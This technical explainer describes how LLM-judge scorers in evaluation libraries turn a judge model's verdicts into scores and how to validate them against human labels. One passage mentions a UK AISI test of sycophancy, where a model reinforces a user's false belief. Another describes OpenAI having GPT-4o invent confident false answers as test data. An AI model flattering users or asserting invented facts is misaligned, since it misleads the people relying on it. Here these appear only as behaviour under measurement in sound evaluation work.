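# LLM-judge scorers for factuality, closed QA, humor, moderation and summary quality, and how to validate them

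## How a library turns a judge's verdict into a score

An LLM-judge scorer uses one language model, the judge, to assess another model's output, and ordinary code to turn the judge's verdict into a number between 0 and 1. Developers who build products on language models often change their prompts, and the underlying models change too, so they rerun a fixed set of test inputs after each change. This kind of test is called an evaluation, or "eval". A run can produce a few thousand outputs, more than most teams can read, so evaluation libraries such as OpenAI Evals, autoevals (from Braintrust), promptfoo and Inspect (from the UK's AI Security Institute) include LLM-judge scorers. These cover, among other things, factual agreement with a known answer, closed QA (short answers, or any output that has to meet a stated requirement), humor, content that breaks a usage policy, and the quality of summaries.

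The meaning of a score of 0.8 depends on the wording of the judge's instructions, the verdicts the judge can choose from, and the number assigned to each verdict, so the same score from two scorers can mean different things.

### Where string matching stops working

The simplest scorers don't use a judge. OpenAI's (2024) introduction to its Evals library gives the example of a question asking what year Obama first won the presidency. The test item comes with a reference answer, "2008", which the scorer treats as right, and one line of code checks whether the output contains it. In a later OpenAI guide, a model sorts IT support tickets into Hardware, Software or Other, and the scorer compares its output with the label a person gave. Both checks work because the tasks have very few correct answers. Portkey's *Decoding OpenAI Evals* advises against using a judge where a check like this will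 do, arguing that judges are less reliable.

The rule starts to fail when the answer can be worded more freely. The documentation for Braintrust's *Autoevals* includes a test question about which country has the highest population. The reference answer is "China" and the model's output is "People's Republic of China". An exact comparison marks this wrong. A looser rule, which accepts any output that contains the reference, marks it right, but it would also accept "India, which overtook China". In another item, the output gives the speed of light as 299,792,458 meters per second and the reference gives it as about 300,000 kilometers per second. A person sees at once that the two agree, but no simple text comparison would match them. A joke or a summary may have no reference string to compare with.

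A judge handles these cases by reading the output. In OpenAI's example, a model writes a joke, and a second request asks a judge to reason step by step about whether it is funny and finish with yes or no. The code counts the joke as a success if the reply ends in "yes". The scorer still uses string matching, but applies it to the judge's reply, whose form the developer can dictate, rather than to the open-ended output.

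### One test item from input to average

Another item from the autoevals documentation shows every step. The input is a GitHub issue, a request that several services in a software project return errors in a common format. The model under test titles the issue "Standardize error responses from GoTrue, Postgres, and Realtime APIs for better DX". The dataset contains a competing title, "Standardize Error Responses across APIs".

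The library first fills in a template, which contains the fixed text of the judge's instructions. In this example, the judge plays a technical project manager who must decide which of two titles better describes an issue. The template has slots for the issue, title 1 (the model's) and title 2 (the rival), but it doesn't identify which title came from the model. The library then adds a general instruction on how to format the reply, including the permitted verdicts, here "1" and "2".

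The code has to find the verdict in the judge's reply. Socket's *autoevals* page, which compares two early versions of the library, shows how this changed. In version 0.0.22, the judge had to write out its reasoning and end with a line like "Answer=X". The code searched the reply for that pattern and took the last match. Version 0.0.23 made the judge call a function named `select_choice`, which returned structured data with separate fields for the reasons and the choice, and the code read the choice field. This removed much of the guesswork, but a judge can still return something the code cannot read, and early autoevals gave such a reply a score of 0.

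The library then uses the score map, a table that assigns a number to each possible verdict. The title scorer's map assigns 1 to the verdict "1" and 0 to the verdict "2", so an item scores 1 if the judge prefers the model's title. The library stores that number together with details such as the judge's choice and its rationale. According to Braintrust's *Interface* page, the specification of a judge-based scorer has two required fields, the prompt and the score map, and three optional ones: which model acts as judge, its temperature (how much randomness goes into its replies) and whether it reasons first.

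Finally, the library averages the scores over all items. If the judge prefers the model's title to the dataset's title for 130 of 200 issues, the reported score is 0.65. This is how often this judge preferred the model's titles to the dataset's, not the share of the model's titles that are good. If the dataset's titles were worse, the same model would score higher.

When a score map has more than two entries, the developer also has to decide what value to give the middle ones. Arize's *Eval Prompt Templates* documentation has a sentiment scorer in which "positive" counts 1.0, "neutral" 0.5 and "negative" 0.0. Ten neutral texts then average 0.5, as do five positive and five negative ones, though for most purposes these are very different results. If the developer had set "neutral" to 0.7, the ten neutral texts would average 0.7 with the same verdicts. Because the developer chooses these values,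 anyone comparing scores from two libraries should check both score maps first.

### The choices behind every scorer

Scorers differ in how much of the standard for judging an output comes from the developer and how much comes from the judge. A factuality scorer needs a reference answer. In the example in Promptfoo's *Model-graded metrics* documentation, the reference is that Sacramento is the capital of California, and the judge checks whether the output is consistent with it. A closed-QA scorer can instead use a criterion, a written requirement such as "Is not apologetic". Other scorers give the judge a source document and ask whether it supports the output's claims. The joke scorer supplies none of these, so the score depends on the judge's own standard for what is funny.

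Most scorers show the judge one output at a time. The title scorer has it compare two titles, and promptfoo's `select-best` has it pick the best of several outputs, such as the funniest tweet. Comparing outputs can be easier than rating one in isolation because the judge doesn't need a fixed standard for what is good enough. But the result is only relative, so one title wins even if both are bad.

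A judge can pick its verdict from a list or give a number. Together AI's evaluation service has a `classify` mode, in which the judge picks from predefined classes, and a `score` mode, in which it gives a number within a range. The template can define each class, but it often doesn't define what each number means, so the judge decides what distinguishes 0.6 from 0.7. Numbers also need a cut-off if the developer wants a pass or a fail. Promptfoo's general-purpose scorer, `llm-rubric`, can take both a pass-or-fail verdict and a numeric score from the judge, and the two can disagree. If the judge returns a pass and a score of 0, the answer passes if the developer set no threshold and fails if the threshold is 1. If the judge returns only a number and there is no threshold, any score above zero passes, so an answer that earned slight partial credit counts the same as a perfect one.

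In OpenAI Evals, the `eval_type` setting controls whether the judge reasons before or after its verdict. Under `cot_classify` (the "cot" is for "chain of thought"), the judge writes out its reasoning and then gives the verdict. Under `classify_cot` it gives the verdict and then explains it, and under `classify` it gives the verdict alone. Portkey lists `cot_classify` as the recommended setting because a language model generates each word based on the words before it, so reasoning can change the verdict only if it comes first. An explanation written afterwards may be a made-up justification, even if it sounds sensible, so a developer can't rely on it to learn why the judge decided as it did. Autoevals also puts the reasons before the choice in its structured reply, and its instructions tell the judge not to state its answer at the outset.

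This setting probably matters less than it did in 2023, because many current models reason privately before they write any visible text. Promptfoo's built-in OpenAI judge, for example, is now GPT-6 Sol with reasoning switched on, and Promptfoo receives only the final reply. Such a judge has in effect reasoned first even if the template allows only a bare letter. When developers host the judge themselves, its private reasoning can leak into the reply, and Promptfoo warns that `select-best` may then mistake a number in that reasoning for the number of the winning output.

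### Where the templates came from

Much of this design goes back to OpenAI's open-source Evals repository, created on 23 January 2023 according to the software index Ecosyste.ms. It holds a framework for running evaluations and a public registry of them. Its templates include `fact` (which offers the judge five options for how an answer relates to a reference), `closedqa`, `battle` (which of two outputs is better) and `humor`. Users could create a different judge by writing a short configuration file with a new prompt and new options, usually without programming.

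Other libraries adopted the templates. Braintrust credits OpenAI's project as the origin of many of the scorers in autoevals and doesn't claim to have new methods. It wanted to let developers run a scorer on a single example, adjust the prompt and see what went wrong. Promptfoo uses OpenAI's public prompts for its factuality and closed-QA scorers. If a team gets similar factuality scores from two of these libraries, the second score isn't independent confirmation of the first, because both come from asking a judge much the same question.

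OpenAI also ran a separate commercial product with nearly the same name, the hosted Evals platform. Customers used its dashboard and API to store test data, configure scorers (which OpenAI calls "graders") and run evaluations on OpenAI's servers. On 3 June 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close the platform. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, existing evaluations become read-only on 31 October, and the dashboard and API shut down on 30 November. DataNorth's *Evals* article points out that the notice covers only the hosted product, not the open-source framework.

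On 1 December, *OpenAI Evals Shutdown* (Gonzales, 2026) still described the shutdown as scheduled, and as of 5 December there is no public confirmation that it happened on the day. Gonzales worries about teams that did not move in time. Unlike a failed test, a test that never ran can go unnoticed if the release pipeline still shows a green light.

OpenAI recommends promptfoo as the replacement. Its migration guide (OpenAI, 2026) explains how to rebuild an evaluation by hand, using the same prompts, test cases and scoring rules in a promptfoo configuration file. It also says developers should validate any rebuilt scorer, especially an LLM judge, before using it to check whether a new version performs worse. The same advice applies to scorers that have not been migrated.

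### What validating a judge means

A score is valid if it measures the property it is named after and, separately, reliable if repeating the measurement gives the same result.

The population item shows how a scorer can give repeatable results without measuring factual accuracy. India has since overtaken China, so "People's Republic of China" is now a wrong answer. A factuality judge that compares it with the reference answer "China" will still find that they agree every time. The score measures agreement with the reference, which is the same as truth only while the reference is true.

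A judge may give different verdicts on the same output in two runs, and providers eventually retire the models used as judges. The early version of autoevals accepted only GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 as judges, and OpenAI set 23 October 2026 as the date for removing the standard versions of both. A team that wants to extend a series of scores from 2023 has to switch judges, and any jump in scores at the switch could come from the product or from the new judge.

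OpenAI said in 2024 that model grading has an error rate and advised developers to check it against human evaluation before running it at scale. The usual check is to have people label a sample of outputs and count how often the judge agrees. The Evals repository had this check built in. Contributors supplied the correct verdict for each item, and the software reported the fraction that the judge matched, which was expected to be close to 1.0 for a good judge.

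Raw agreement can be very misleading when most outputs are good. In this invented example, people and a judge separately labeled the same 100 outputs as good or bad.

| | Human label: good | Human label: bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge's verdict: good** | 88 | 8 | 96 |
| **Judge's verdict: bad** | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| **Total** | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The judge and the humans agree on 88 + 2 = 90 of the 100 outputs. But a program that calls every output good would also agree with the humans on 90.

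The 90% combines the judge's results on good and bad outputs, while sensitivity and specificity report them separately. Sensitivity is the share of outputs with a given property that the judge marks as having it. Here the property is being good, so sensitivity is 88 out of 90, or 98%. Specificity is the share of outputs without the property that the judge marks as lacking it, which is 2 out of 10, or 20%. This judge recognizes nearly all the good outputs but misses four out of five bad ones, and finding bad outputs is usually the reason for running the test. The two figures swap if the property is badness, so it helps to check which property a scorer is named after. A moderation scorer, for example, looks for violations, so the same table would give it a sensitivity of 20%.

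Kappa puts the correction for chance into a single figure. It starts from the agreement to expect if judge and humans gave their verdicts independently of each other, each at their own usual rate. In the table the humans say "good" 90% of the time and the judge 96%, so both would say "good" on 0.90 × 0.96 = 86.4% of outputs and both would say "bad" on 0.10 × 0.04 = 0.4%, which makes 86.8% by chance alone. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most there could have been:

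kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.900 − 0.868) / (1 − 0.868) ≈ 0.24

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. The program that calls everything good gets exactly 0. If 50 of 100 outputs were good and 50 were bad, and the judge got five of each wrong, raw agreement would again be 90%, but kappa would be 0.8.

Kappa depends on the mix of good and bad outputs as well as on the judge. A judge that is right on 90% of good outputs and 90% of bad ones has a kappa of 0.8 on an evenly mixed sample, but only about 0.59 on a sample in which 90% of the outputs are good. Sensitivity and specificity do not change with the mix, as long as the good and bad outputs are of the same sort as before, so they are better figures to carry over from one dataset to another.

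A weak judge can also hide most of a drop in quality from the average score. The judge in the table passes 96% of outputs when people rate 90% as good. If the product gets much worse and only 70% of its outputs are good, the judge still passes 98% of the good outputs and 80% of the bad ones, for a score of about 93%. The 20-point drop in quality lowers the reported score by less than four points.

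## Factuality: comparing an answer with a reference

The factuality template gives the judge the question, the reference (as an expert's answer) and the output (as a "submitted answer"). The judge must ignore differences in style, grammar and punctuation and pick one of five letters, each standing for a relation between the facts in the two answers.

### The five options

Promptfoo's *Evaluating factuality* has an example of each option:

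| Option | Reference | Output |
|---|---|---|
| **A**: subset of the reference, consistent with it | Paris is the capital of France and has 2.1 million people | Paris is the capital of France |
| **B**: superset of the reference, consistent with it | Paris is the capital of France | Paris is the capital of France and home to the Eiffel Tower |
| **C**: same details | The Earth orbits the Sun | The Sun is orbited by the Earth |
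| **D**: disagreement | Paris is the capital of France | Lyon is the capital of France |
| **E**: different, but not in a way that matters for factuality | The Moon is 384,400 km away | The Moon is about 384,000 km away |

A and B are about how much the output covers, D is about conflict, and E is about whether a difference matters. Because the options are based on different criteria, some outputs fit none of them well, but the judge still has to choose a letter. Suppose the reference gives the capital and its population, and the output gives the capital and mentions the Eiffel Tower. The output leaves out one fact and adds another, so it is neither a subset nor a superset of the reference, and it contradicts nothing in it.

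Other outputs fit several options. In the autoevals item on the speed of light, the output gives 299,792,458 meters per second and the reference gives about 300,000 kilometers per second. E is defensible because the two figures differ only by rounding, as in the Moon example. B is also defensible because the output gives the exact value and the reference gives only an approximation. A judge could also pick C because both texts state the same quantity. Only D looks wrong, because the reference includes the word "approximately", but a judge that makes a mistake converting the units might choose it.

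Braintrust publishes this item in two programming languages. In the TypeScript version, the reference gives the exact figure as well as the rounded one. The output leaves out part of that reference, so A is also defensible. The output is correct in both versions.

### Three score maps for the same letters

The score map determines whether the choice of letter matters. Promptfoo's default map gives 1 to every option except D, according to its *Factuality* page. The autoevals map reportedly gives 0.4, 0.6, 1, 0 and 1 for A to E. *Challenge 6.3*, a lesson in a free online AI course, uses those numbers in its own version of the scorer. OpenAI's *Custom LLM as a Judge to Detect Hallucinations with Braintrust* (2024), a worked example for developers, gives 0.5 to a subset and 0 to a superset.

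The table applies all three maps to the same invented set of 100 verdicts.

| Verdict | Number of outputs | Promptfoo default | Autoevals (reported) | OpenAI's example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, subset | 20 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| B, superset | 30 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| C, same details | 30 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D, disagreement | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E, harmless difference | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Average score** | | **0.90** | **0.66** | **0.50** |

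The 0.90 means the judge found no disagreement with the reference in 90% of outputs. The 0.66 is an average score, not a share of outputs, and as with the sentiment scorer, very different sets of verdicts can produce the same average. A developer comparing two versions of a product learns more from the five letter counts than from the average.

The speed-of-light answer's score also depends on the map. Under promptfoo's default, it scores 1 whether the judge picks B, C or E. Depending on that choice, it scores 0.6 or 1 under the reported autoevals map, and 0 or 1 under OpenAI's map.

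These middle verdicts may also change from run to run. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) ran four experimental graders twice on up to 427 answers. "Cannot judge" and in-between relations such as "partial" were the least repeatable verdicts, while decisions between correct and incorrect were far more stable. They recommend giving similar scores to verdicts that a judge easily confuses. OpenAI's map gives dissimilar scores to B and E, which are easy to confuse, at least for answers like the speed of light.

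*Challenge 6.3* explains that a subset answer's score of 0.4 means it is correct but incomplete, but someone who sees only the number on a dashboard will probably think the answer is bad. Solace's *Evaluators* page describes a platform that includes a ready-made factuality judge and passes any score of 0.5 or more. With the scores reported for autoevals, that cut-off would fail an answer for leaving out a detail and pass one that adds an unchecked detail.

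Promptfoo suggests lowering the superset score if a developer worries about incorrect additions, and its sample configuration sets the score to 0.8. That lowers the average, but every superset still passes because promptfoo counts any score above zero as a pass. Supersets fail only if the developer sets the score to 0, which also fails answers with true and useful additions.

Some scorers use fewer grades. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) describes the Answer Accuracy metric from RAGAS, another evaluation library. The judge gives 0 if the answer doesn't align with the reference, 2 if it aligns partially and 4 if it aligns exactly. The library runs the judge twice, with the texts in a different order each time, then divides each grade by 4 and averages the two. If the judge gives 4 in one order and 2 in the other, the score is 0.75. This reduces the effect of the order, but the partial grade doesn't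 distinguish an answer that omits something from one that adds something.

### Asking only whether a fact is present

Inspect's `model_graded_fact` scorer checks whether an output contains a given fact, without using the five relations. According to the *Scorers* page from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), it is meant for outputs too complex for text matching. The R package vitals has a scorer of the same name, and its source code, in vitals' *Model-based scoring*, shows the full template. Much like the five-option template, it begins with an expert answer, a submission and an instruction to ignore style, but then asks only, "Does the submission contain the content in the expert answer?" The judge explains its reasoning and ends with C for correct or I for incorrect.

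This question requires the output to include everything in the reference, but allows it to add claims that the reference doesn't contain. One of the test items in vitals asks who created the R programming language, with the reference "Ross Ihaka and Robert Gentleman". An output that names only Ihaka should fail, but one that names both men and wrongly adds a third can pass because it contains the expert's content. Under the five-option template, a judge could call that answer a disagreement, because the reference implies that there were two creators.

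If a judge classified the answers as in the table above, `model_graded_fact` would fail the 20 subsets and the 10 disagreements and pass the rest, for a score of 0.70. Developers can also allow a third grade, P for partially correct, which counts as 0.5 by default, according to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.scorer* reference page. If the judge gave all 20 subsets a P, the score would be 0.80, making five different scores so far for the same 100 outputs.

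The narrower question suits long outputs in which one fact matters. If the task is to find the year of R's first full release, a three-paragraph answer that includes "2000" completes the task. But the score shouldn't be reported as "factual accuracy", because the judge isn't instructed to check the rest of the answer.

### OpenAI's test with invented answers

OpenAI's worked example of October 2024 proposed a score map and also tested whether a judge that picks one of the five options detects wrong answers better than a judge that rates them from 1 to 10.

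The questions came from CoQA, a public dataset of passages with questions and answers about them. OpenAI took 40 passages, with 629 questions in total, and had GPT-4o answer each question without seeing the passage. OpenAI instructed GPT-4o to make up an answer and sound confident, and to add invented details if it knew the real answer.

To remove simple yes-or-no answers, the code then dropped any answer that contained the string "yes" or "no", which also removes answers with words like "know", "another" and "north". This left 270 invented answers.

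GPT-4o was also the judge. It was given the question, the real answer and the invented one, but not the passage. Some items were very easy. For example, one question, taken out of its conversation, was just "What?", and the invented answer traced the word to an ancient city called Whatopia.

For the two rating judges, the code rescaled the ratings so that 1 became 0 and 10 became 1. Since all the answers were supposed to be wrong, the ideal score was 0, and each judge's result on an item was 1 minus the score it gave.

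| What the judge did | Average result |
|---|---|
| Gave a rating from 1 to 10 | 95.35% |
| Wrote out its reasoning, then gave a rating | 92.10% |
| Wrote out its reasoning, then picked one of the five options | 98.15% |

The first result, which OpenAI's commentary gives as "almost 94%", measures how close the scores were to 0, not how many verdicts were right. It therefore doesn't support OpenAI's worry that 6% of the answers might be misjudged. If the judge had rated 113 answers 2 and the other 157 answers 1, the result would also have been 95.35%, though no wrong answer would have received a good rating. Asking the judge for reasons made the result slightly worse. After reading one of its explanations, OpenAI concluded that the judge was using its own standard for partial credit.

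The 98.15% for the five options means the judge wrongly awarded a total of 5 points across 270 answers. It could have labeled five of them C or E, ten of them A, or some mixture.

This result is less impressive than it looks, for two reasons. First, every item was meant to be wrong, so a program that gave everything a 0 would score 100% and beat all three judges. The test therefore gives some evidence of the judges' specificity (how often they reject wrong answers) but none of their sensitivity (how often they accept correct ones). OpenAI tried each judge on only one correct answer beforehand, and it was identical to the reference.

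The second is the score map. OpenAI set option B to zero for this test because it was looking for hallucinations. GPT-4o had instructions to add false details to answers it knew, and a judge is likely to call a right answer with false details a superset. If the judge chose B for 27 of the 270 answers (OpenAI doesn't give the number), Promptfoo's default map would have lowered the result to 88% or less with the same verdicts. The test had no answers with true additions, so setting B to zero could only improve the result. The rating judges had no instruction to penalize additions, so the comparison with them is also uneven.

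### Tests with human labels

A better test uses real outputs, some right and some wrong, that people have labeled. Three papers from 2025 and 2026 report tests of this kind on judges that chose between "correct" and "incorrect".

The highest agreement comes from *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), which used a language model to label answers for training a smaller, cheaper judge. Eleven people checked a random sample, making 3,212 annotations, and agreed with the model's labels 97.5% of the time. The tasks included multiple-choice questions, math problems and finding an answer in a passage, where there is usually little doubt about which answers are right.

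Agreement was lower in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). The judge, GPT-4o, compared each response with a correct answer and an incorrect one. On 235 responses, it agreed with one human rater 90.2% of the time and with the other 86.0%, while the raters agreed with each other 95.7% of the time. The paper treats this as validation, which may be fair for its purposes, but the judge disagreed with each rater more than twice as often as the raters disagreed with each other.

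Neither of these results shows which way the judge erred. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal questions about statutes, gives the full breakdown for GPT-4o's answers:

| | Human label: correct | Human label: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge's verdict: correct** | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| **Judge's verdict: incorrect** | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The judge and the human graders agreed on 88.3% of answers, which gives a kappa of about 0.74. The judge rejected 97% of the answers that the humans marked wrong (specificity, 27.1 out of 28.0) and accepted 85% of those they marked right (sensitivity, 61.2 out of 72.0). Almost all the errors were right answers that the judge rejected, so the judge's grades gave an accuracy of 62%, compared with 72% from the human grades.

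Some of these rejected answers were consistent with the reference but less specific, which is option A in the five-option template. A judge with only two verdicts has to decide whether an incomplete answer is good enough, and this one was stricter than the people. With five options, it could have labeled these answers as subsets, and the developer's score map would have set their credit. None of the three papers tested the five-option template, so they don't show how reliably a judge tells A from B or E.

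### Agreement with a reference is not truth

In *Beyond Case Law*, the human raters could see the official answer and the relevant legal documents. High agreement between the judge and raters in a test like this shows that the judge applies the reference much as people would, but not that the reference is right or covers everything the output claims.

Promptfoo's guide introduces factuality as the question of whether a model's answer is "actually true", but its first example shows that the scorer checks whether the answer is consistent with a reference. The reference is that Paris is the capital of France. The output adds that Paris has been the capital since 987, and the guide calls the answer factually accurate. The added claim is doubtful, since French kings later governed from Versailles for about a century. But the reference contains no dates for it to contradict, so the answer counts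 as a superset and scores 1 by default. The reference would give no grounds for rejecting 1987 either. A judge might notice such an error and choose D (disagreement) anyway, but the template doesn't ask it to check additional claims. Checking them requires other evidence, such as the source document that a summarization scorer uses.

An incomplete reference lets more errors go undetected. The same guide warns against references such as "The U.S. government has three branches" and recommends naming all three. An output that lists the executive, the legislature and the central bank is consistent with that short reference, since it also has three branches, but it clearly disagrees with a reference that names the actual branches.

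A reference can also contain too much. Another of the guide's examples of a reference to avoid gives the freezing point of water in Celsius and Fahrenheit and adds that ice floats. If the question is just "At what temperature does water freeze?", then "0 degrees Celsius" is a complete answer, but it is a subset of this reference and so scores 0.4 under the reported autoevals map.

The opposite error, failing a right answer because the reference is wrong or incomplete, seems to be more common. Feng and colleagues measured it on EVOUNA, a dataset of answers from five question-answering systems, labeled by their agreement with a list of reference answers. Two annotators labeled 400 of the answers by looking up the facts themselves, without seeing the references, and a third person settled their 44 disagreements. About 30% of the answers labeled incorrect in EVOUNA were factually correct, while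 about 4% of those labeled correct were factually incorrect.

Suppose a scorer reproduces such labels perfectly and accepts 700 of 1,000 answers. If the same error rates hold, about 672 of the accepted answers and 90 of the rejected ones are correct, so the true accuracy is about 76% rather than the measured 70%. The gap may also differ between models, because a model that knows recent facts will probably lose more points to an outdated reference than one whose knowledge is as old as the dataset.

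Feng and colleagues also tested judges that are given only the reference list, using the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The two-verdict judge gave wrong answers an average score of 0.03, which is very good, but gave correct answers an average of only 0.80. The legal study showed the same pattern, although its human labels concern agreement rather than facts.

Their own scorer, FactForm, accepts an answer that matches the reference unless the judge finds a false statement about what the question asked. For other answers, it uses a short note based on Wikipedia passages, retrieved using the question alone so that the answer can't influence the evidence. FactForm gave correct answers an average score of 0.92 and wrong ones 0.07. It rejects far fewer right answers than the two-verdict judge but accepts somewhat more wrong ones. A team that uses the five-option template and has time to check only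 some verdicts by hand should probably start with the Ds, because a mismatch with the reference is much weaker evidence that an answer is wrong than a match is that it's right.

### When the judge overrules the reference

A judge's knowledge from training can override the reference it is given. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing correct references with wrong ones.

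One of their questions asks about the best goalkeeper, and the original reference is Gianluigi Buffon. In one version they replaced him with another goalkeeper, Jens Lehmann, and in another with a name picked at random from the dataset's answers, Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer. For each reference, the judge saw one output that matched it and one that didn't. The instructions define correctness as agreement with the provided reference, so a judge that follows them should accept the first output and reject the second, even when the reference is absurd.

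The drops were largest on SciQ, a set of science questions, when the replacement was random:

| Judge | Accuracy with original reference | Accuracy with random replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen-3-30B with reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

GPT-4o scored about 50%, the same as a judge that rejected every output would. In most of the errors, the judge rejected an output that matched the reference it had been given. Llama fell below 50%, so it must also have accepted some outputs that gave the original answer and contradicted the reference. When Lee and colleagues instead chose replacements that matched what the judge had learned, the drop almost disappeared, so the judges could follow the procedure as long as it didn't conflict with that knowledge.

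Lee and colleagues conclude that the weakness persists in more capable models and that better prompts don't fix it. This seems too strong for GPT-5, whose accuracy fell by no more than 2.8 percentage points on any of the four datasets. The reasoning version of Qwen also did much better than the ordinary one. The problem now seems to affect mainly older judges and those that don't reason before answering, which teams may still use because they are cheap.

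With such a judge, a factuality score measures agreement with both the reference and what the judge learned in training. Sometimes that helps, as when the judge rejects an answer that matches an outdated reference. But the judge's training can be out of date too. If a team corrects the reference in the population example from "China" to "India", an old judge may still reject "India". The team can check for this using the study's method, by replacing the references in a few dozen items, writing an output to match each new reference, and counting how many of those outputs the judge accepts.

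## Closed QA: judging short answers and stated criteria

In practice, the judge in Braintrust's `ClosedQA` scorer reads an output and decides, yes or no, whether it meets a written criterion. Braintrust's *Autoevals TypeScript API* describes the scorer as a test of whether an output answers the input "using knowledge built into the model", and adds that developers can specify criteria. The name and description suggest closed-book question answering, in which a model answers from memory, without documents or a search tool, but the scorer can't detect whether a model remembered an answer or looked it up.

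### One criterion, yes or no

The OpenAI Evals template has slots for the task, the output and the criterion, but none for a reference answer. The autoevals version likewise takes an input and criteria, according to Braintrust's *Namespace* page. LangChain, another library for building on language models, has a closely related template that adds a reference slot. Its instructions are for the judge to reason step by step about each criterion and then print a single character.

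Promptfoo's *Model-graded Closed QA* uses the same prompt. An output passes if the judge's reply ends in Y and fails if it ends in N. Developers can substitute their own prompt, and the sample replacement asks only for Y or N, which drops the reasoning step.

In one of Promptfoo's examples, a model explains quantum computing and the judge checks separately whether the explanation avoids technical jargon and whether it includes a practical real-world example. A judge can check both by reading the output, but an explanation can meet both criteria and still be wrong. Another sample criterion is "Provides a clear answer without hedging or uncertainty", which a confident claim that Lyon is the capital of France would meet and an honest "I'm not sure" would not.

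Inspect's counterpart is `model_graded_qa`, which uses the same C and I grades as `model_graded_fact`. According to UK AISI's *Model Grading* page, the criterion comes from the `target` field of each test item. That field can hold a rule, such as "The answer should name Paris as the capital of France", or just a reference answer, such as "Paris". If the field is empty, the judge gets no criterion and has to use its own standard if it still returns a grade.

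In some tests, no item has a target, so the developer writes one fixed criterion into the template. UK AISI does this in an example that measures sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The judge marks a response incorrect if it reinforces the user's false belief instead of giving accurate information. To apply this criterion, the judge must determine whether the belief is false, even though the criterion seems to be about tone. Any criterion that includes words like "correct" or "accurate" also requires a factual judgment.

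### When the judge has to know the answer

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, measured how well judges recognize correct answers to questions they can't answer themselves. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with worked answers, spending about an hour on each. One is about how a two-year telephone lease affects a set of accounts. The researchers added 40 math and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older public benchmark. GPT-4 had written the reference answers for those, and the researchers corrected 15 of the 40 because they were wrong or relied on invalid reasoning.

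Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people marked each of the 1,200 responses, counting a response as wrong if any part of it was wrong. The researchers dropped the 14% of responses on which the markers reached no clear verdict, leaving 1,036. Five of the six models then acted as judges. Since people had also marked the judges' own answers, the researchers could separate the questions each judge answered correctly from those it got wrong.

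Each judge graded the responses with no reference, with its own answer as the reference, and with the human-written reference. The table gives each judge's agreement with people, measured by kappa, when the judge graded one response at a time.

| Judge | Questions it got right: no reference | Questions it got right: human reference | Questions it got wrong: no reference | Questions it got wrong: own answer | Questions it got wrong: human reference |
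|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, every judge's verdicts were close to chance on the questions it had answered wrong itself. Kappa depends on the mix of right and wrong responses, which probably differs between easy and hard questions, so the safest comparisons are within the last three columns, where the responses stay the same and only the reference changes. There, GPT-4o's kappa rises from 0.16 to 0.81, a difference far larger than the margins of error, which are about 0.14 for each figure.

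Having the judge work out its own answer first doesn't solve the problem. On questions GPT-4o had got wrong, its kappa when comparing a right response with a wrong one was 0.30 with no reference and 0.16 with its own answer as the reference. Judges also wrongly accepted their own responses more often than those of other models, especially when they had no reference or used their own answer as one.

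A wrong reference can be worse than no reference. On the questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five judges together had a kappa of 0.69 with human references, 0.46 with none and 0.21 with references that people had edited to be wrong. Kappa was 0.61 when the references were GPT-4o's own answers, which people had confirmed were correct. So a developer can let a model draft the references, as long as a person checks them.

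These judges date from 2024, and current models can answer many more of the questions, so a judge is now close to guessing on fewer of them. That doesn't help a team testing a new model on questions at the limit of what any model can do. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no statistical correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

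A team that wants to use a criterion such as "is correct" can first have the judge answer the questions itself. If a person marks those answers, the team can see which questions need references.

### With a reference: trivia questions in 2024

*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) is an early and careful study of judges that have a reference answer. The researchers chose an easy task so that disagreements would reflect differences between the judges rather than difficulties with the questions. Nine models answered 400 questions from TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions with short reference answers. Eleven language models and two string-matching rules then marked each answer correct or incorrect. On a sample of 1,200 answers, individual people agreed with the majority verdict of three human markers 98.5% of the time.

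The study reports both raw agreement and Scott's pi, which is calculated like kappa except that chance agreement is based on the average of the two raters' rates of saying "good". For the invented table in the first section, that average is 93%, so chance agreement is 0.93² + 0.07² = 0.870 and pi is about 0.23, compared with a kappa of 0.24.

Most judges had high raw agreement with people. Llama-3 8B, for example, agreed with people on well over 80% of answers, but its pi was only 0.59. The three best judges, GPT-4 Turbo and the 70B versions of Llama-3 and Llama-3.1, had a pi of 0.87 or 0.88, compared with 0.96 for people.

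Thakur and colleagues also compared the total score each judge gave a model with the score people gave it. Judges with a pi above 0.8 were within about 5 points, while some with high raw agreement were 10 to 20 points off. Thakur and colleagues add that even judges with more than 90% agreement could be off by more than 10 points. That is impossible for a single model's answers, because each disagreement changes the score by at most one answer, so more than 90% agreement keeps the error below 10 points. The 90% is presumably an average over several models, with lower agreement on some of them.

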